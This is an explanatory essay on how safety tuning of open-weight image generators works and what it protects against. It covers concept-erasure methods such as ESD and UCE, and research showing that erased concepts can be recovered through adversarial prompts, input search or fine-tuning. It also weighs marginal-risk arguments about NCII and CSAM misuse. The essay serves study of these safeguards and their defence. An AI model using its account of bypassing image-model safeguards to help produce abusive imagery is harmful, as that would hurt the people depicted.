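# What safety tuning of open-weight image generators actually protects against

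## Open-weight image generators and the people who use them

An open-weight image generator makes pictures from written descriptions, and its developer has published the trained parameters so that anyone can download, run and alter it. Stable Diffusion, which the company Stability AI released in August 2022, made these generators popular. The leading families in 2026 include FLUX, from the German company Black Forest Labs, and Qwen-Image, from the Chinese company Alibaba. People use them for illustrations, product photographs, concept art and, often, private amusement. Some use them to make sexual images of real people without their consent (non-consensual intimate imagery, or NCII) or child sexual abuse material (called AI CSAM when AI made all or part of it).

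To make that harder, several developers safety-tune their models before release, training or editing them to avoid producing certain kinds of images. The value of this tuning is open to doubt because anyone who has the parameters can alter them again, and older, untuned models can still be downloaded. A company building a drawing app for schools and a man who wants to turn a colleague's photograph into a fake nude may start from the same tuned model, but the tuning affects them differently. Understanding the difference requires some knowledge of what these models are and how people share them.

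### From a prompt to a picture

A text-to-image model turns a written prompt into a picture. Most of the open ones are diffusion models or close relatives. To train one, the developer adds random noise to a huge number of captioned images and adjusts a neural network until it can separate the noise from the picture, using the caption as a guide. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, often for a few dozen steps, removing some of the noise each time and steering towards the prompt. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), the paper behind Stable Diffusion, introduced a way to do this with much less computation, in which the network works on a compressed version of the picture and a separate decoder expands the result to full size.

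Alibaba's *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) gives the sizes of the generator's parts. A language-and-vision model with 7 billion parameters processes the prompt. A much smaller network compresses pictures eightfold in each direction and keeps 16 numbers at every remaining point, so a colour picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels shrinks from about 3.1 million numbers to about 262,000. The denoising network, which sits between them, has 20 billion parameters. People usually mean this network when they say "the model", and it is the part they usually retrain.

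An image-editing model takes a picture as well as a prompt. Qwen-Image processes the user's picture twice, once for what it shows and once for its exact appearance, so it can change the colour of someone's hair without changing their face. Editing makes abuse considerably easier, because a text-only model can depict a private person only if somebody has first trained it on photographs of that person, while an editing model needs just one photograph, supplied at the moment of use. Most recent open releases can both generate images from text and edit existing ones. They include the FLUX.2 family and H3-Image, whose weights the Chinese company MiniMax published in November 2026, according to TechNode's *MiniMax releases H3-Image weights, says model can generate 4K images* (2026).

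### What a download contains

The weights are a file of numbers. FLUX 3 Image Klein has 5.6 billion of them, which take up 11.2 gigabytes at two bytes each, about the size of a video game. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026), the announcement of the October release, reports that a compressed build runs on gaming graphics cards with as little as 8 gigabytes of memory, and that an RTX 4070, a card for home computers, produces a picture in under nine seconds. Once the file is on the disk, the user needs no account or connection to the developer, so nobody at the company sees the prompts.

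With a closed model, by contrast, the user sends a prompt to the company's server, where the company can refuse it, log it or ban the account. Developers decide for each model whether to release the weights openly or keep them closed. Black Forest Labs launched its faster FLUX 3.1 Image on 3 December 2026 as a paid online service for the public, and offered the weights only to companies that take out a licence (Black Forest Labs, *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image*, 2026).

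Some open-weight image generators are too large for hobbyists to run, and the models that spread widely are the ones that fit on a home computer. HunyuanImage 3.0, from the Chinese company Tencent, has 80 billion parameters and needs data-centre hardware, according to the recruitment firm Second Talent. The reference set-up for Nvidia's Nemotron-Labs-Image, a 30-billion-parameter model that builds a picture from a sequence of tokens instead of denoising it, uses four data-centre cards, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达开放新生图模型权重，完整框架部分评测超GPT Image 2* (2026).

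### Base models, checkpoints and LoRAs

The general-purpose generator that a developer releases is called a base model. Other people fine-tune it, which means training it further on images they choose, and save the result as a checkpoint, a complete set of weights. Some people instead combine existing checkpoints, typically by averaging their weights, to make a merged model. Developers encourage this customisation because it is a large part of what makes an open model attractive. The October FLUX release included a base checkpoint that Black Forest Labs built specifically for fine-tuning.

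A checkpoint is as large as the model it came from, and that makes it clumsy to store and share. The usual way round the problem is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, devised for language models and which works on the same kind of matrix in an image generator. They guessed that the change fine-tuning makes to a weight matrix is simple enough to write down with few numbers. Let W be a matrix with d rows and k columns. Training leaves W untouched and learns two thin matrices instead: B, with d rows and r columns, and A, with r rows and k columns. The altered matrix is

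W' = W + BA

The person training the LoRA sets the rank, r, far below d and k. BA has the same shape as W, so the two can be added entry by entry. (Hu and colleagues also multiply BA by a constant, which doesn't affect the count below.) B starts as all zeros, so the add-on changes nothing at first.

Qwen-Image's denoising network, for example, has 24 attention heads of 128 numbers each, for a width of 3,072. A square matrix of that width contains 3,072 × 3,072 = 9,437,184 numbers. A rank-16 update needs 3,072 × 16 = 49,152 numbers for each of A and B, or 98,304 in all, about 1% of the original. At two bytes per number, the full matrix takes 18.9 megabytes and the update takes 0.2.

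The saving makes LoRAs easy to share, because everyone who uses the base model already has W and needs only the difference. In their largest example, with the language model GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut a 350-gigabyte checkpoint to a 35-megabyte add-on by adapting only some of the matrices at rank 4. They calculate that a hundred adapted versions take up about 354 gigabytes, including the base model, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies. Training a LoRA also takes less memory than training the whole model. A user can add BA to the weights, subtract it again and replace it with another LoRA, or merge it permanently and save the result as a new checkpoint.

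A LoRA works only with the base model it was trained for and that model's close descendants. A new base model therefore starts without the library of LoRAs that people have built for older ones.

People share these files on model hubs. The best known in the West are Hugging Face and Civitai. For *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched eight hubs for models that their makers advertise for purposes the hubs prohibit or restrict. The great majority of the models they found were LoRAs. They also found that hubs copy one another's listings and files, so a model that one hub removes may remain available on another.

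Hugging Face also hosts Spaces, web pages that run a model in the browser. Stability AI put the Stable Diffusion weights and a Space online together in 2022, according to Weights & Biases' *Stable Diffusion Gets Public Release*. Someone who downloads the weights has full control over how they run, while a visitor to the Space gets the model, settings and filters that its owner chose.

### Where a safeguard can sit

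Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) describes the company's safeguards as layers, and most of what any developer does fits the same scheme. Publishing a model's weights changes who controls each layer.

| Place | What the safeguard does | Who can remove it once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer filters out unwanted images so that the model does not learn from them | Nobody can put the missing images back into the released file, but anyone who can train the model further can supply others |
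| Tuned weights | The developer trains or edits the model to avoid certain images | Anyone who can fine-tune it, and anyone who downloads an altered copy from such a person |
| Safety checker | A separate classifier blocks a finished image before the user sees it | Whoever runs the model; a visitor to someone else's app cannot |
| Hosted service | The operator filters prompts, uploads and outputs, and can ban users | Only the operator, though users can leave and run a copy of their own |
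| Licence | The developer forbids some uses and may require filters | Nobody can delete it, but anyone can ignore it until the developer finds out |

The safety checker is the easiest protection to remove, because it is part of the software around the model and the weights work just as well without it. The effects of data filtering and safety tuning are in the weights themselves, so people who download the model get them by default, and removing them takes work.

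Licences can differ even within one model family. FLUX.2 [klein] comes in 9-billion and 4-billion-parameter versions. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX Non-Commercial License v2.1*, which covers the larger one, requires users to run content filters or review images before passing them on. It forbids them to make NCII or CSAM or to remove the model's protections, and it applies the same restrictions to every altered version. The smaller one is released under Apache 2.0, a standard permissive software licence, and the company only encourages filters. Its model card, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [klein] 4B Base*, lists NCII and the exploitation of minors among prohibited uses, but also states that nothing in the card restricts the licence. For the version that needs the least hardware, the list is therefore closer to a request, backed only by ordinary criminal law.

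Much of the safety work therefore falls to whoever offers the model to the public. NVIDIA, which also distributes the 4-billion-parameter version, tells its users to add their own content filtering, abuse monitoring and access controls.

### Four kinds of user

Ordinary users want harmless pictures and run a model with few or no changes. They depend on default safety, meaning how rarely the model produces a harmful image when used as released. If an innocent prompt produces a nude, default safety has failed, whether or not someone could deliberately make the model produce the same image.

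Deployers offer a model to other people through an app, a website or a Hugging Face Space. They choose the model and which safeguards to keep for everyone who uses it. A safety-tuned model gives careful deployers a better starting point and provides some protection by default when a deployer is careless.

Opportunistic misusers have bad intentions but little patience, and they do not search for or build special tools. A teenager, for example, might try a classmate's photograph in whatever editing app is already on their phone, and give up or do something else if the app refuses.

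Determined misusers either download an altered model or make one. Making one requires suitable images, some skill and a graphics card that can handle the training, while downloading one requires only a search and an installation. Black Forest Labs expects its tuning to raise the "expertise, data, and compute barrier" for anyone who tries to put unsafe behaviour back into a model. It may well do so, but once someone has made an altered model and shared the file, others can download it without facing that barrier.

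These groups describe conduct, and people move between them. An opportunistic misuser who can't get what they want from one tool may look for another, and how often that happens is an empirical question. The operator of a nudify service, an app or website that turns a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude, is both a deployer and a determined misuser. Most of the service's customers may be only opportunistic, but it gives them access to an altered model they would never have found themselves.

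### From Stable Diffusion to FLUX 3

Stability AI published Stable Diffusion on 22 August 2022. OpenAI's DALL-E could already make pictures from text, but it ran only on OpenAI's servers. A week after the release, the programmer Simon Willison wrote that Stable Diffusion was different because "they released the whole thing" (Willison (2022), in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*). The licence allowed commercial use and made users responsible for using the model ethically and legally. The main technical safeguard was a safety checker, which Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* described as on by default and "readily adjusted". The French trade publication ActuIA pointed out that users could also switch it off. It also reported that the weights had leaked before the official release and that 4chan users were already making nudes with them.

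Developers then began to move safeguards into the models. Stability AI filtered adult images out of the training set for Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022. The company's safety page, *Stable Safety*, applies one of its commitments to the versions it developed exclusively. The original Stable Diffusion was joint work with CompVis, a university research group, and the company Runway. SDXL, a larger successor, came out in July 2023 and became the base for a large family of community models.

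Black Forest Labs, whose team had worked on Stable Diffusion, launched in August 2024 with FLUX.1, according to movetheneedle.news' *Black Forest Labs widens access to AI image generation* (2026). Its main models grew from 12 billion parameters in FLUX.1 to 32 billion in FLUX.2, according to a University of Virginia course guide. For FLUX.2, the company filtered nudity, pornography and known CSAM out of the training data, tuned the models in several rounds, and hired an outside firm, Cinder, to attack them before each of five open releases. The smaller FLUX 3 Image Klein followed in October 2026.

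Its main open rivals are Chinese. Qwen-Image appeared in August 2025 with 20 billion parameters, and Alibaba's report mentions a filter against sexual and violent images in the first of seven data-filtering stages. The newer Qwen-Image-2.1 has only 7 billion parameters and runs on consumer hardware. *Alibaba's open-weight Qwen-Image-2.1* (gen-ai.news, 2026) reports that it comes with a research licence and that commercial users need a separate one. Another Alibaba team makes Z-Image, which has about 6 billion parameters and is also small enough for a home computer. Tencent's HunyuanImage, with 80 billion parameters, completes the list of model families that appear most often in the tests and surveys of 2026.

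None of these releases took an earlier one out of circulation. Black Forest Labs concedes that it cannot fully withdraw all the copies of a model if somebody finds a weakness after release. Many copies exist for good reasons. The makers of an image app called Beenga keep a byte-for-byte duplicate of the small FLUX.2 [klein] model in case the original is "moved, gated or withdrawn", according to Beenga's *FLUX.2 [klein] 4B pinned mirror*, and the Apache licence allows this. People also keep copies of the untuned models of 2022, so those remain available, together with the checkpoints and LoRAs built on them since. When Wang and colleagues sorted the harmful community models in their study by base model in 2026, the first two generations of Stable Diffusion still made up the second-largest family.

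## How safety tuning changes a model

Developers can make a model safer by choosing its training data or by changing its weights after training. Black Forest Labs describes its weight changes only in outline, as "targeted fine-tuning" to suppress certain concepts and guard against misuse through text prompts and uploaded images. Academic researchers publish their methods in full, so their papers show what such tuning does to a model, though a company's method may differ.

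### Filtering the training data

A model trained without a certain kind of image is less likely to learn to make one. But image generators are good at combining things they have learned separately. If someone asks for a picture of an astronaut on a horse, the model will make one even if its training data contained none, because it has learned about astronauts, horses and riding from other pictures.

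Filtering only the forbidden images out of the training data is not enough. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) split the American legal definition of CSAM into two concepts: a person under 18 and sexually explicit conduct. A model may learn the first from family photographs and the second from legal pornography, and combine them without having seen an abusive image. The developer therefore has to keep at least one of the two concepts out of the training data.

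One reason Black Forest Labs gives for its filter is that it should help stop users "combining lawful features into an unlawful composite image". The child-safety group Thorn and the non-profit All Tech Is Human recommend removing children from any dataset that includes adult sexual content, and OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow the two groups' recommendations. One team took the more drastic option of removing people from its dataset altogether, and its model could not draw them even in harmless scenes.

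Filters also miss some of the images they are meant to remove. The training data for FLUX 3 includes more than a billion images, according to a summary by Black Forest Labs (2026), and nobody can check that many by hand. Creţu and colleagues tested more than 20 automated ways to find children in images and captions. The best found 94% of them, which at web scale would leave millions behind. The team then trained models from scratch on filtered data and measured how hard it was to get a picture of a child wearing glasses, a harmless stand-in for the images the filter is meant to prevent. With filtering, it took only a few more attempts. As a side effect, the filtered models had trouble drawing playgrounds and were less likely to draw a young woman when the prompt asked for a woman or a mother.

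Counting attempts is a useful way to think about any default safeguard. If each attempt succeeds with probability r, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

Suppose a filter cuts r from 50% to 20% (invented numbers). Someone who makes one unlucky request is then much less likely to get an unsafe image. But a person who wants such an image needs only 14 attempts instead of 5 for a 95% chance of success, and the extra nine take a minute or two on a home computer.

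### Training a model away from a concept

A developer who finds a gap in the filter after training has to train the model again. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) reports that retraining on filtered data for Stable Diffusion 2.0 took 150,000 hours of GPU time, and that the new model still produced about half as many images with nudity as the old one on the same test prompts. The paper proposes a method that takes less compute, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which starts from a finished model and needs no new images, only a few words naming the unwanted concept. ESD is now an old method, but researchers still build on it and compare newer concept-erasure methods with it.

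ESD uses two copies of the model. One stays frozen and the other learns. As in ordinary image generation, each copy looks at a noisy picture and predicts the noise in it. When the prompt is the unwanted concept, the training pushes the second copy's prediction towards this target:

e(x) − η[e(x,c) − e(x)]

- x is a partly denoised picture.
- c is the unwanted concept, written as a prompt, such as "nudity" or the name of an artist.
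- e(x,c) is the noise that the frozen original predicts when it gets c as its prompt.
- e(x) is the noise that the frozen original predicts with an empty prompt.
- η (eta) sets how hard the training pushes. The standard version uses 1.

(The predictions also depend on how far the denoising has got, which the formula leaves out.)

The difference in square brackets is what the concept contributes to the prediction. The original model adds this contribution, and the target subtracts it. Suppose the original model predicts 0.2 for one number in the picture with an empty prompt and 0.5 with the concept. The contribution is 0.3, so with η = 1 the target is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. The prompt now lowers the number by 0.3 instead of raising it.

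Image generators usually amplify a prompt's effect so that the picture follows it more closely, which also amplifies the reversal. A common setting multiplies the prompt's contribution by 7.5. The original model would then end up at 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.3 = 2.45, and the tuned one at 0.2 − 7.5 × 0.3 = −2.05, provided that tuning hasn't changed its prediction for an empty prompt.

The target follows from a statement about probabilities. Gandikota and colleagues want the new model to produce an image x with a probability proportional to

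P(x) / P(c|x)^η

where P(x) is the original model's probability of producing the image and P(c|x) is the probability that the image shows the concept. Take two images that the original was equally likely to make, one with a 90% chance of showing the concept and the other with a 1% chance. With η = 1, the new model should make the second one 90 times as often as the first. Bayes' rule turns this aim into a difference between predictions with and without the prompt, which the frozen copy can supply.

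Training then repeats a short loop, which Gandikota and colleagues run 1,000 times. The learning copy starts generating a picture of the unwanted concept and stops partway. The frozen copy makes two predictions from the unfinished picture, one with the concept as its prompt and one with no prompt. The program combines these predictions into the target and adjusts the learning copy to match it.

The effect of safety tuning depends heavily on which weights the training may change. In Stable Diffusion, the prompt influences the picture through the cross-attention layers, while other layers shape it regardless of the prompt. Erasing Van Gogh's style by changing only the cross-attention layers removed it from pictures whose prompts named him and barely changed other artists' styles. Changing the other layers also removed parts of his style from pictures in many other artists' styles. The wider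 effect is better for nudity, because a model can produce nudes from prompts that never mention them, and ordinary users need protection from such accidents.

Newer models need a different version of the formula. FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 use flow matching, in which the network predicts a velocity (the direction and speed at which a noisy picture should move towards a finished one) instead of the noise. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes an adaptation of ESD that replaces the noise predictions with velocities. The change is simple but seems to work poorly. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) found that hostile prompts still got nudity out of an ESD-tuned FLUX model about 70% of the time, and attributes the poor results to differences in architecture as well as in the training objective. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (October 2026) still uses ESD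 as a point of comparison.

### Editing the weights directly

Some changes need no training loop, because a formula gives the best new weights directly. The best-known method of this kind is UCE, introduced in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) and now used mainly as a baseline. UCE edits the cross-attention matrices, which take in an embedding (a list of numbers representing a piece of text) and pass a signal to the part of the network that generates the image.

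Call the original matrix W₀ and the edited one W. The developer lists some concepts to redirect, with embeddings cᵢ, and chooses a new output vᵢ for each. The developer also lists concepts to preserve, with embeddings cⱼ. UCE picks the W that minimises

Σᵢ ‖W cᵢ − vᵢ‖² + Σⱼ ‖W cⱼ − W₀ cⱼ‖²

The first sum measures how far the redirected concepts land from their new outputs, and the second how far the preserved concepts have moved from their old ones. This is an ordinary least-squares problem, and its solution is

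W = (Σᵢ vᵢcᵢᵀ + Σⱼ W₀cⱼcⱼᵀ)(Σᵢ cᵢcᵢᵀ + Σⱼ cⱼcⱼᵀ)⁻¹

UCE might replace the output for an artist's style with the original output for the word "art". For nudity, it uses the original output for an empty prompt. The edit takes less than a minute.

A two-dimensional example shows what can go wrong. W₀ is the identity matrix, which returns every input unchanged. The edit redirects (1, 0) to zero and preserves (0.6, 0.8). Using zero instead of an empty prompt simplifies the arithmetic. The first bracket has rows (0.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64). The second has rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64), and its inverse has rows (1, −0.75) and (−0.75, 2.125). Multiplying the first bracket by this inverse gives a W with rows (0, 0.75) and (0, 1).

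The new matrix sends (1, 0) to zero and returns (0.6, 0.8) unchanged, as the developer asked. But it also changes (0, 1) to (0.75, 1), even though (0, 1) was on neither list and has nothing in common with the redirected concept.

This happens because the preserved concept partly overlaps with the redirected one. After the edit, an input's first coordinate no longer affects the output, but the first coordinate of the preserved output must still be 0.6. The matrix can only produce that value from the second coordinate, as 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. As a result, every other input with a nonzero second coordinate also has 0.75 times that coordinate as the first coordinate of its output.

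The natural fix is to add (0, 1) to the list of things to preserve. The formula then gives a W with rows (0.18, 0.24) and (0, 1).

| Input | Original output | Output after the first edit | Output with (0, 1) also on the preserve list |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), to redirect | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.18, 0) |
| (0.6, 0.8), to preserve | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.3, 0.8) |
| (0, 1), unrelated | (0, 1) | (0.75, 1) | (0.24, 1) |

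The unrelated concept moves less, but 18% of the unwanted one has come back and the edit now damages the concept it used to preserve. With only two dimensions, the formula can't fully remove one concept and leave the other two unchanged. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, which leaves much more room, but a general-purpose model also has more concepts to protect than anyone can list. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (Kumar, Joly and colleagues, 2026) reports that in full-sized models, too, weak edits leave traces of the concept and strong ones spoil the pictures, and that the effects of repeated edits accumulate.

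If the lists contain fewer concepts than there are dimensions, of which there are hundreds, the second bracket has no inverse. *Empty SPACE* (2026), a method in this family, uses a version of the objective with a third term, which makes the inverse exist and helps protect other concepts. The method also keeps the edited matrix sparse, with many entries equal to zero.

### Rewarding safer pictures

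ESD and UCE fix a target in advance. Reward-based tuning instead scores pictures the model makes and makes the high-scoring kind more likely. Developers usually reward a picture for matching its prompt, but the best match for an explicit prompt is an explicit picture, so the scoring has to reconcile prompt matching with safety.

Kumar, Deria and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDiffusion-R1*, avoid this problem by changing the prompt used by the scorer. Their scorer is a version of CLIP, a model that turns both texts and images into vectors of length 1 and places matching ones close together. The reward is the dot product of the prompt's vector and the image's vector, which is 1 for a perfect match. To get a "safety direction", v, the team averages the vectors of some safe descriptions, subtracts the average for some unsafe ones, and rescales the result to length 1. If a prompt's vector z points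 away from v, the scorer replaces it with z + αv, rescaled to length 1, where the strength α is 0.5.

In an example with invented numbers, the first coordinate represents the general scene and the second represents safety, so v = (0, 1). An explicit prompt has the vector (0.96, −0.28). The model makes two pictures of the scene, an explicit one at (0.96, −0.28) and a clothed one at (0.96, 0.28). Scored against the original prompt, the explicit picture gets 1.00 and the clothed one 0.84. Steering moves the prompt to about (0.97, 0.22), which changes the scores to 0.87 for the explicit picture and nearly 1.00 for the clothed one. The clothed picture now scores higher, but only if it still shows the scene the user described.

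The training compares pictures made from the same prompt. It takes each picture's reward, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. In the example, this gives the clothed picture +1 and the explicit one −1. Training then adjusts the model in small steps to make pictures like the positively scored ones more likely, with a penalty for changing it too much. Because the model learns from pictures it has just made, the feedback addresses its current mistakes.

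Kumar, Deria and colleagues also tried simply penalising pictures for matching an unsafe prompt. This removed nearly all the nudity but made the pictures much worse, presumably because a model can avoid matching a prompt by drawing almost anything else. The choice of reward also affects which harms decline. The variant with the fewest detections of nudity (15, against 31 for the main version) produced far more inappropriate images overall (33%, against 18%).

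The method was tested on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model, and a run took about 72 GPU-hours. *FlowErase-RL* applies a similar idea to FLUX. Its reward combines the output of a nudity detector with a score for how well the picture matches a cleaned-up version of the prompt. Some training batches instead use harmless prompts and reward the model for staying close to reference pictures. The share of these batches grows as the erasure improves.

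### Offensive words inside pictures

Newer models can write legible text on signs, T-shirts and newspapers, so an image can be harmful because of its words even when the scene is harmless, such as a panda holding a placard with an offensive message. Kumar, Blanchard and colleagues tested safeguards built for offensive scenes or offensive language in *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (AAAI 2026). They found that the safeguards either left the offensive words readable or garbled harmless text almost as badly as the offensive text.

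Their own method trains the model to substitute harmless words for offensive ones. They collected 437 offensive words and had GPT-4 suggest a harmless replacement for each. They put 337 of these word pairs into 218 prompt templates to make 73,466 pairs of training prompts, and kept the other 100 word pairs for testing. For each pair of prompts, they generated a picture with the offensive word, saved some of the model's intermediate calculations, and reused them to generate the same picture with the harmless word. The two pictures were almost identical except for the writing.

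During training, the model gets the offensive prompt and a noisy copy of the offensive picture, and has to reconstruct the harmless picture. In symbols, the training minimises

‖w(t)[f(x, t, p) − y]‖²

where p is the embedding of the offensive prompt, x is the offensive picture with noise added, t is the amount of noise, f is the model's attempt at a clean picture, and y is the harmless version. The weight w(t) gives more importance to the later steps, where the letters become clear.

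The team applies this as a LoRA, only to the few attention layers that earlier research had linked to writing text. When they applied it to all the comparable layers of Stable Diffusion 3, it disrupted offensive words far less. The tuned models also scrambled offensive words that were missing from the training set, which suggests that they had learned something more general than a list. But in a user study, harmless words also became harder to read.

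A developer can therefore add a safeguard with the same kind of small file that hobbyists use to add a drawing style. The format does not make a safety update more permanent than any other update.

### What stays in the weights

Most of these methods redirect unwanted prompts to different outputs. ESD steers the output away from what the prompt describes, UCE gives the prompt the output of a blander one, and the text method makes an offensive prompt produce a harmless picture. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, describe mapping the concept to something neutral, or to an empty prompt, as the common principle of earlier erasure work. Their own method also redirects concepts, but it chooses a different target for each one to reduce the damage to related concepts.

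If a user asks a tuned model for a dog and gets a pleasant picture without one, the model may have lost the ability to generate dogs, or tuning may only have redirected the word "dog" to other images. The user can't tell which from the picture alone, because an image generator also makes a coherent picture from a string of random letters.

In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) tested whether erasure removes a model's ability to draw a concept or only stops ordinary prompts from producing it. They used seven methods to erase ten kinds of object and three art styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4. With ordinary prompts, all seven seemed to work, and a classifier recognised the erased object in fewer than 5% of the pictures. The team then searched for other inputs that might bring the concept back, gave the models part of a picture to complete, and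 added extra noise during generation. For two of the methods, UCE and the version of ESD that changes only cross-attention, the input search brought the concept back in most of the pictures, which showed that the models could still draw it.

This casts doubt on the original claim by ESD's inventors that it "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". Two of them, Rohit Gandikota and David Bau, also co-wrote the later study. The 2023 claim was right that users can't switch ESD off the way they can switch off a safety checker, but a safeguard can be built into the weights without removing the content it is meant to block from what the model has learned.

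The training itself explains much of this. ESD trains the model to make a specified prediction when it receives the unwanted prompt. Once the prediction is right, the training doesn't push the model to change anything else, and the quickest way to correct the prediction is often to alter the connection between the words and the picture. Developers also add training terms that keep other concepts intact, and these discourage deeper changes. A model uses much of the same knowledge to draw a nude as to draw a swimmer or a wrestler, so a developer who removed all of it would also remove a good deal of harmless ability. Lu and colleagues found some support for this, as the methods that best resisted their searches also did the most damage to unrelated objects.

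Some recent work tries to make the redirection harder to undo. Kumar, Joly and colleagues use a method called BLOCK on models including Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX. In these models, information from the prompt must pass through a narrow layer to reach the generator. BLOCK replaces that layer with one that separates the information into distinct features, so that the developer can disable the ones linked to an unwanted concept. The team calls the change "non-removable" because the model needs the new layer to work, so nobody can simply detach it. This is an improvement over an add-on, but BLOCK leaves the generator itself unchanged, and anyone with the file can train the new layer's weights further.

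Redirection is mostly good enough for ordinary users, who type normal prompts and don't care whether the model has forgotten how to draw something or just fails to draw it. The difference matters once someone changes the weights, because an ability that is still present may need little training to recover. He, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* that edits often weaken even when the later training is unrelated. Data filtering comes closest to keeping a concept out of the model entirely, but Creţu and colleagues found that fine-tuning can teach the concept even when the filter missed nothing.

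## What tuning can do while untuned models stay available

A person set on making abusive images can use the older, untuned models that are still available instead of defeating the tuning of a new one. This is the main reason to doubt that tuning a new release does much to prevent deliberate misuse.

### The substitution argument

We can score each model by its usefulness to a determined misuser, counting picture quality, convenience and how readily it produces abusive images. The best untuned model already in circulation scores u. The new model would score n without tuning, and n is higher than u. Once the developer tunes it, the misuser must spend effort, measured as c on the same scale, to undo the tuning or find a copy that somebody else has altered.

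The misuser can settle for the old model, worth u, or make the effort and use the new one, worth n − c. A rational one picks whichever is higher. Compared with getting the new model untuned, the loss is

n − max(u, n − c) = min(n − u, c)

In an invented example, an old untuned model is worth u = 6 to a misuser, a new model is worth n = 8, and undoing the new model's tuning takes effort c = 5. With tuning, the new model is worth only 3 after that effort, so the misuser goes back to the old model and loses 2 points. If the tuning were ten times harder to undo, c would be 50 and the loss would still be 2. However well tuning works, it can't take away more than the new model's lead over the old ones, and it takes away nothing if the new model has no lead for this purpose.

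The argument depends on people knowing what tools exist, comparing them and being willing to switch. Determined misusers generally fit that description, but most other people don't.

### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

The marginal risk of a new release is the harm it adds beyond what existing tools already allow. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a six-step method for assessing it. The analyst first identifies the threat and the people behind it, then describes the risk that existed without open models and the defences against it. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, assesses how easily new defences could deal with the added risk, and states the remaining uncertainties.

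Kapoor and colleagues use non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) as one of their two worked examples. People had long made fake nudes in Photoshop, and users of a Telegram bot built on older techniques had made more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. The researchers found that open generators still added considerable risk, because people could fine-tune them to depict a particular person and share the fine-tuned models with others who had no expertise. The researchers saw little hope of a technical remedy, since even if future models had robust safeguards, "already-released models will continue to be misused."

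*Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), came to a similar view of the harm. It concluded that the use of open models to make CSAM and NCII adds risk beyond that posed by closed models and existing technologies. One of its examples was Stable Diffusion 1.5, which has only 860 million parameters.

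But NTIA also set three conditions for calling a risk marginal. The risk must be greater with open weights than with closed ones, it must be greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, and it must come from future releases, "over and above" the weights that people can already download. Open image generators as a class easily meet the first two conditions. Under the third, a new generator's marginal risk is only what it adds to the risk from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its successors, which is n − u.

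People can therefore agree on the concept of marginal risk and still reach opposite conclusions. Someone who compares open generators with Photoshop finds a large marginal risk, while a developer who compares next month's model with last month's finds a small one. Both may have calculated it correctly. Only the second comparison is directly relevant to what tuning one more model achieves, but it is a bad guide to how much harm is acceptable. NTIA itself warned that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another.

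Later writers have explained why, mostly with language models in mind. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 workshop paper, separates a baseline without modern AI from one that includes the most dangerous models already available. Measured against the second baseline, every model can look safe enough while the total risk becomes unacceptable. If each release raised misuse by 5% (an invented figure), ten releases would raise it by 63%. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario and argues that companies or regulators must first set a tolerable level of risk and then measure additions against it.

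The newest reply comes from the Chinese AI company Z.AI and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) accept that an open model adds minimal risk if it only replicates abilities that are already cheap and accessible. They also want developers to check periodically whether small increases in risk have added up.

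The baseline also depends on what developers do. If each one skips tuning because the others have, u keeps pace with n, and each is right that tuning its own model would have achieved nothing. If they all tune, the available untuned models stop improving and n − u grows with every generation. A post on the forum LessWrong, *marginal risk is bs*, objects to marginal-risk reasoning among leading AI companies on roughly this ground, calling it anti-cooperative. The objection has some force for image generators too, but cooperation is fragile because a single capable untuned release permanently raises u for everyone.

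### Small obstacles

The substitution argument is at its weakest with people who won't go to much trouble. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, tested a close relative of it. Several leading AI companies reserve the right to lower their safeguards if a rival releases an equally capable model with weaker ones, on the grounds that total risk would hardly change. For misuse, Williams and colleagues reply, this is true only if three conditions hold:

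- Bad actors know about the rival's riskier model.
- They can switch to it with little friction.
- They gain nothing from using the two models together.

The brief rates the first two conditions as questionable and the third as unlikely to hold. It analyzes how people might behave and has no data on how often they switch, but its conditions fit image generators well. Determined misusers meet the first two almost by definition, but the teenager with a classmate's photograph may meet neither if they have never heard of open-weight models and own only a phone. The third condition matters even for experts. People often combine image tools, so a new untuned model could be useful to someone who already has all the old ones.

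The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, likewise notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards from open models. It describes deleting a model from a hub as "a significant barrier to many casual malicious users", although motivated people can still get copies elsewhere.

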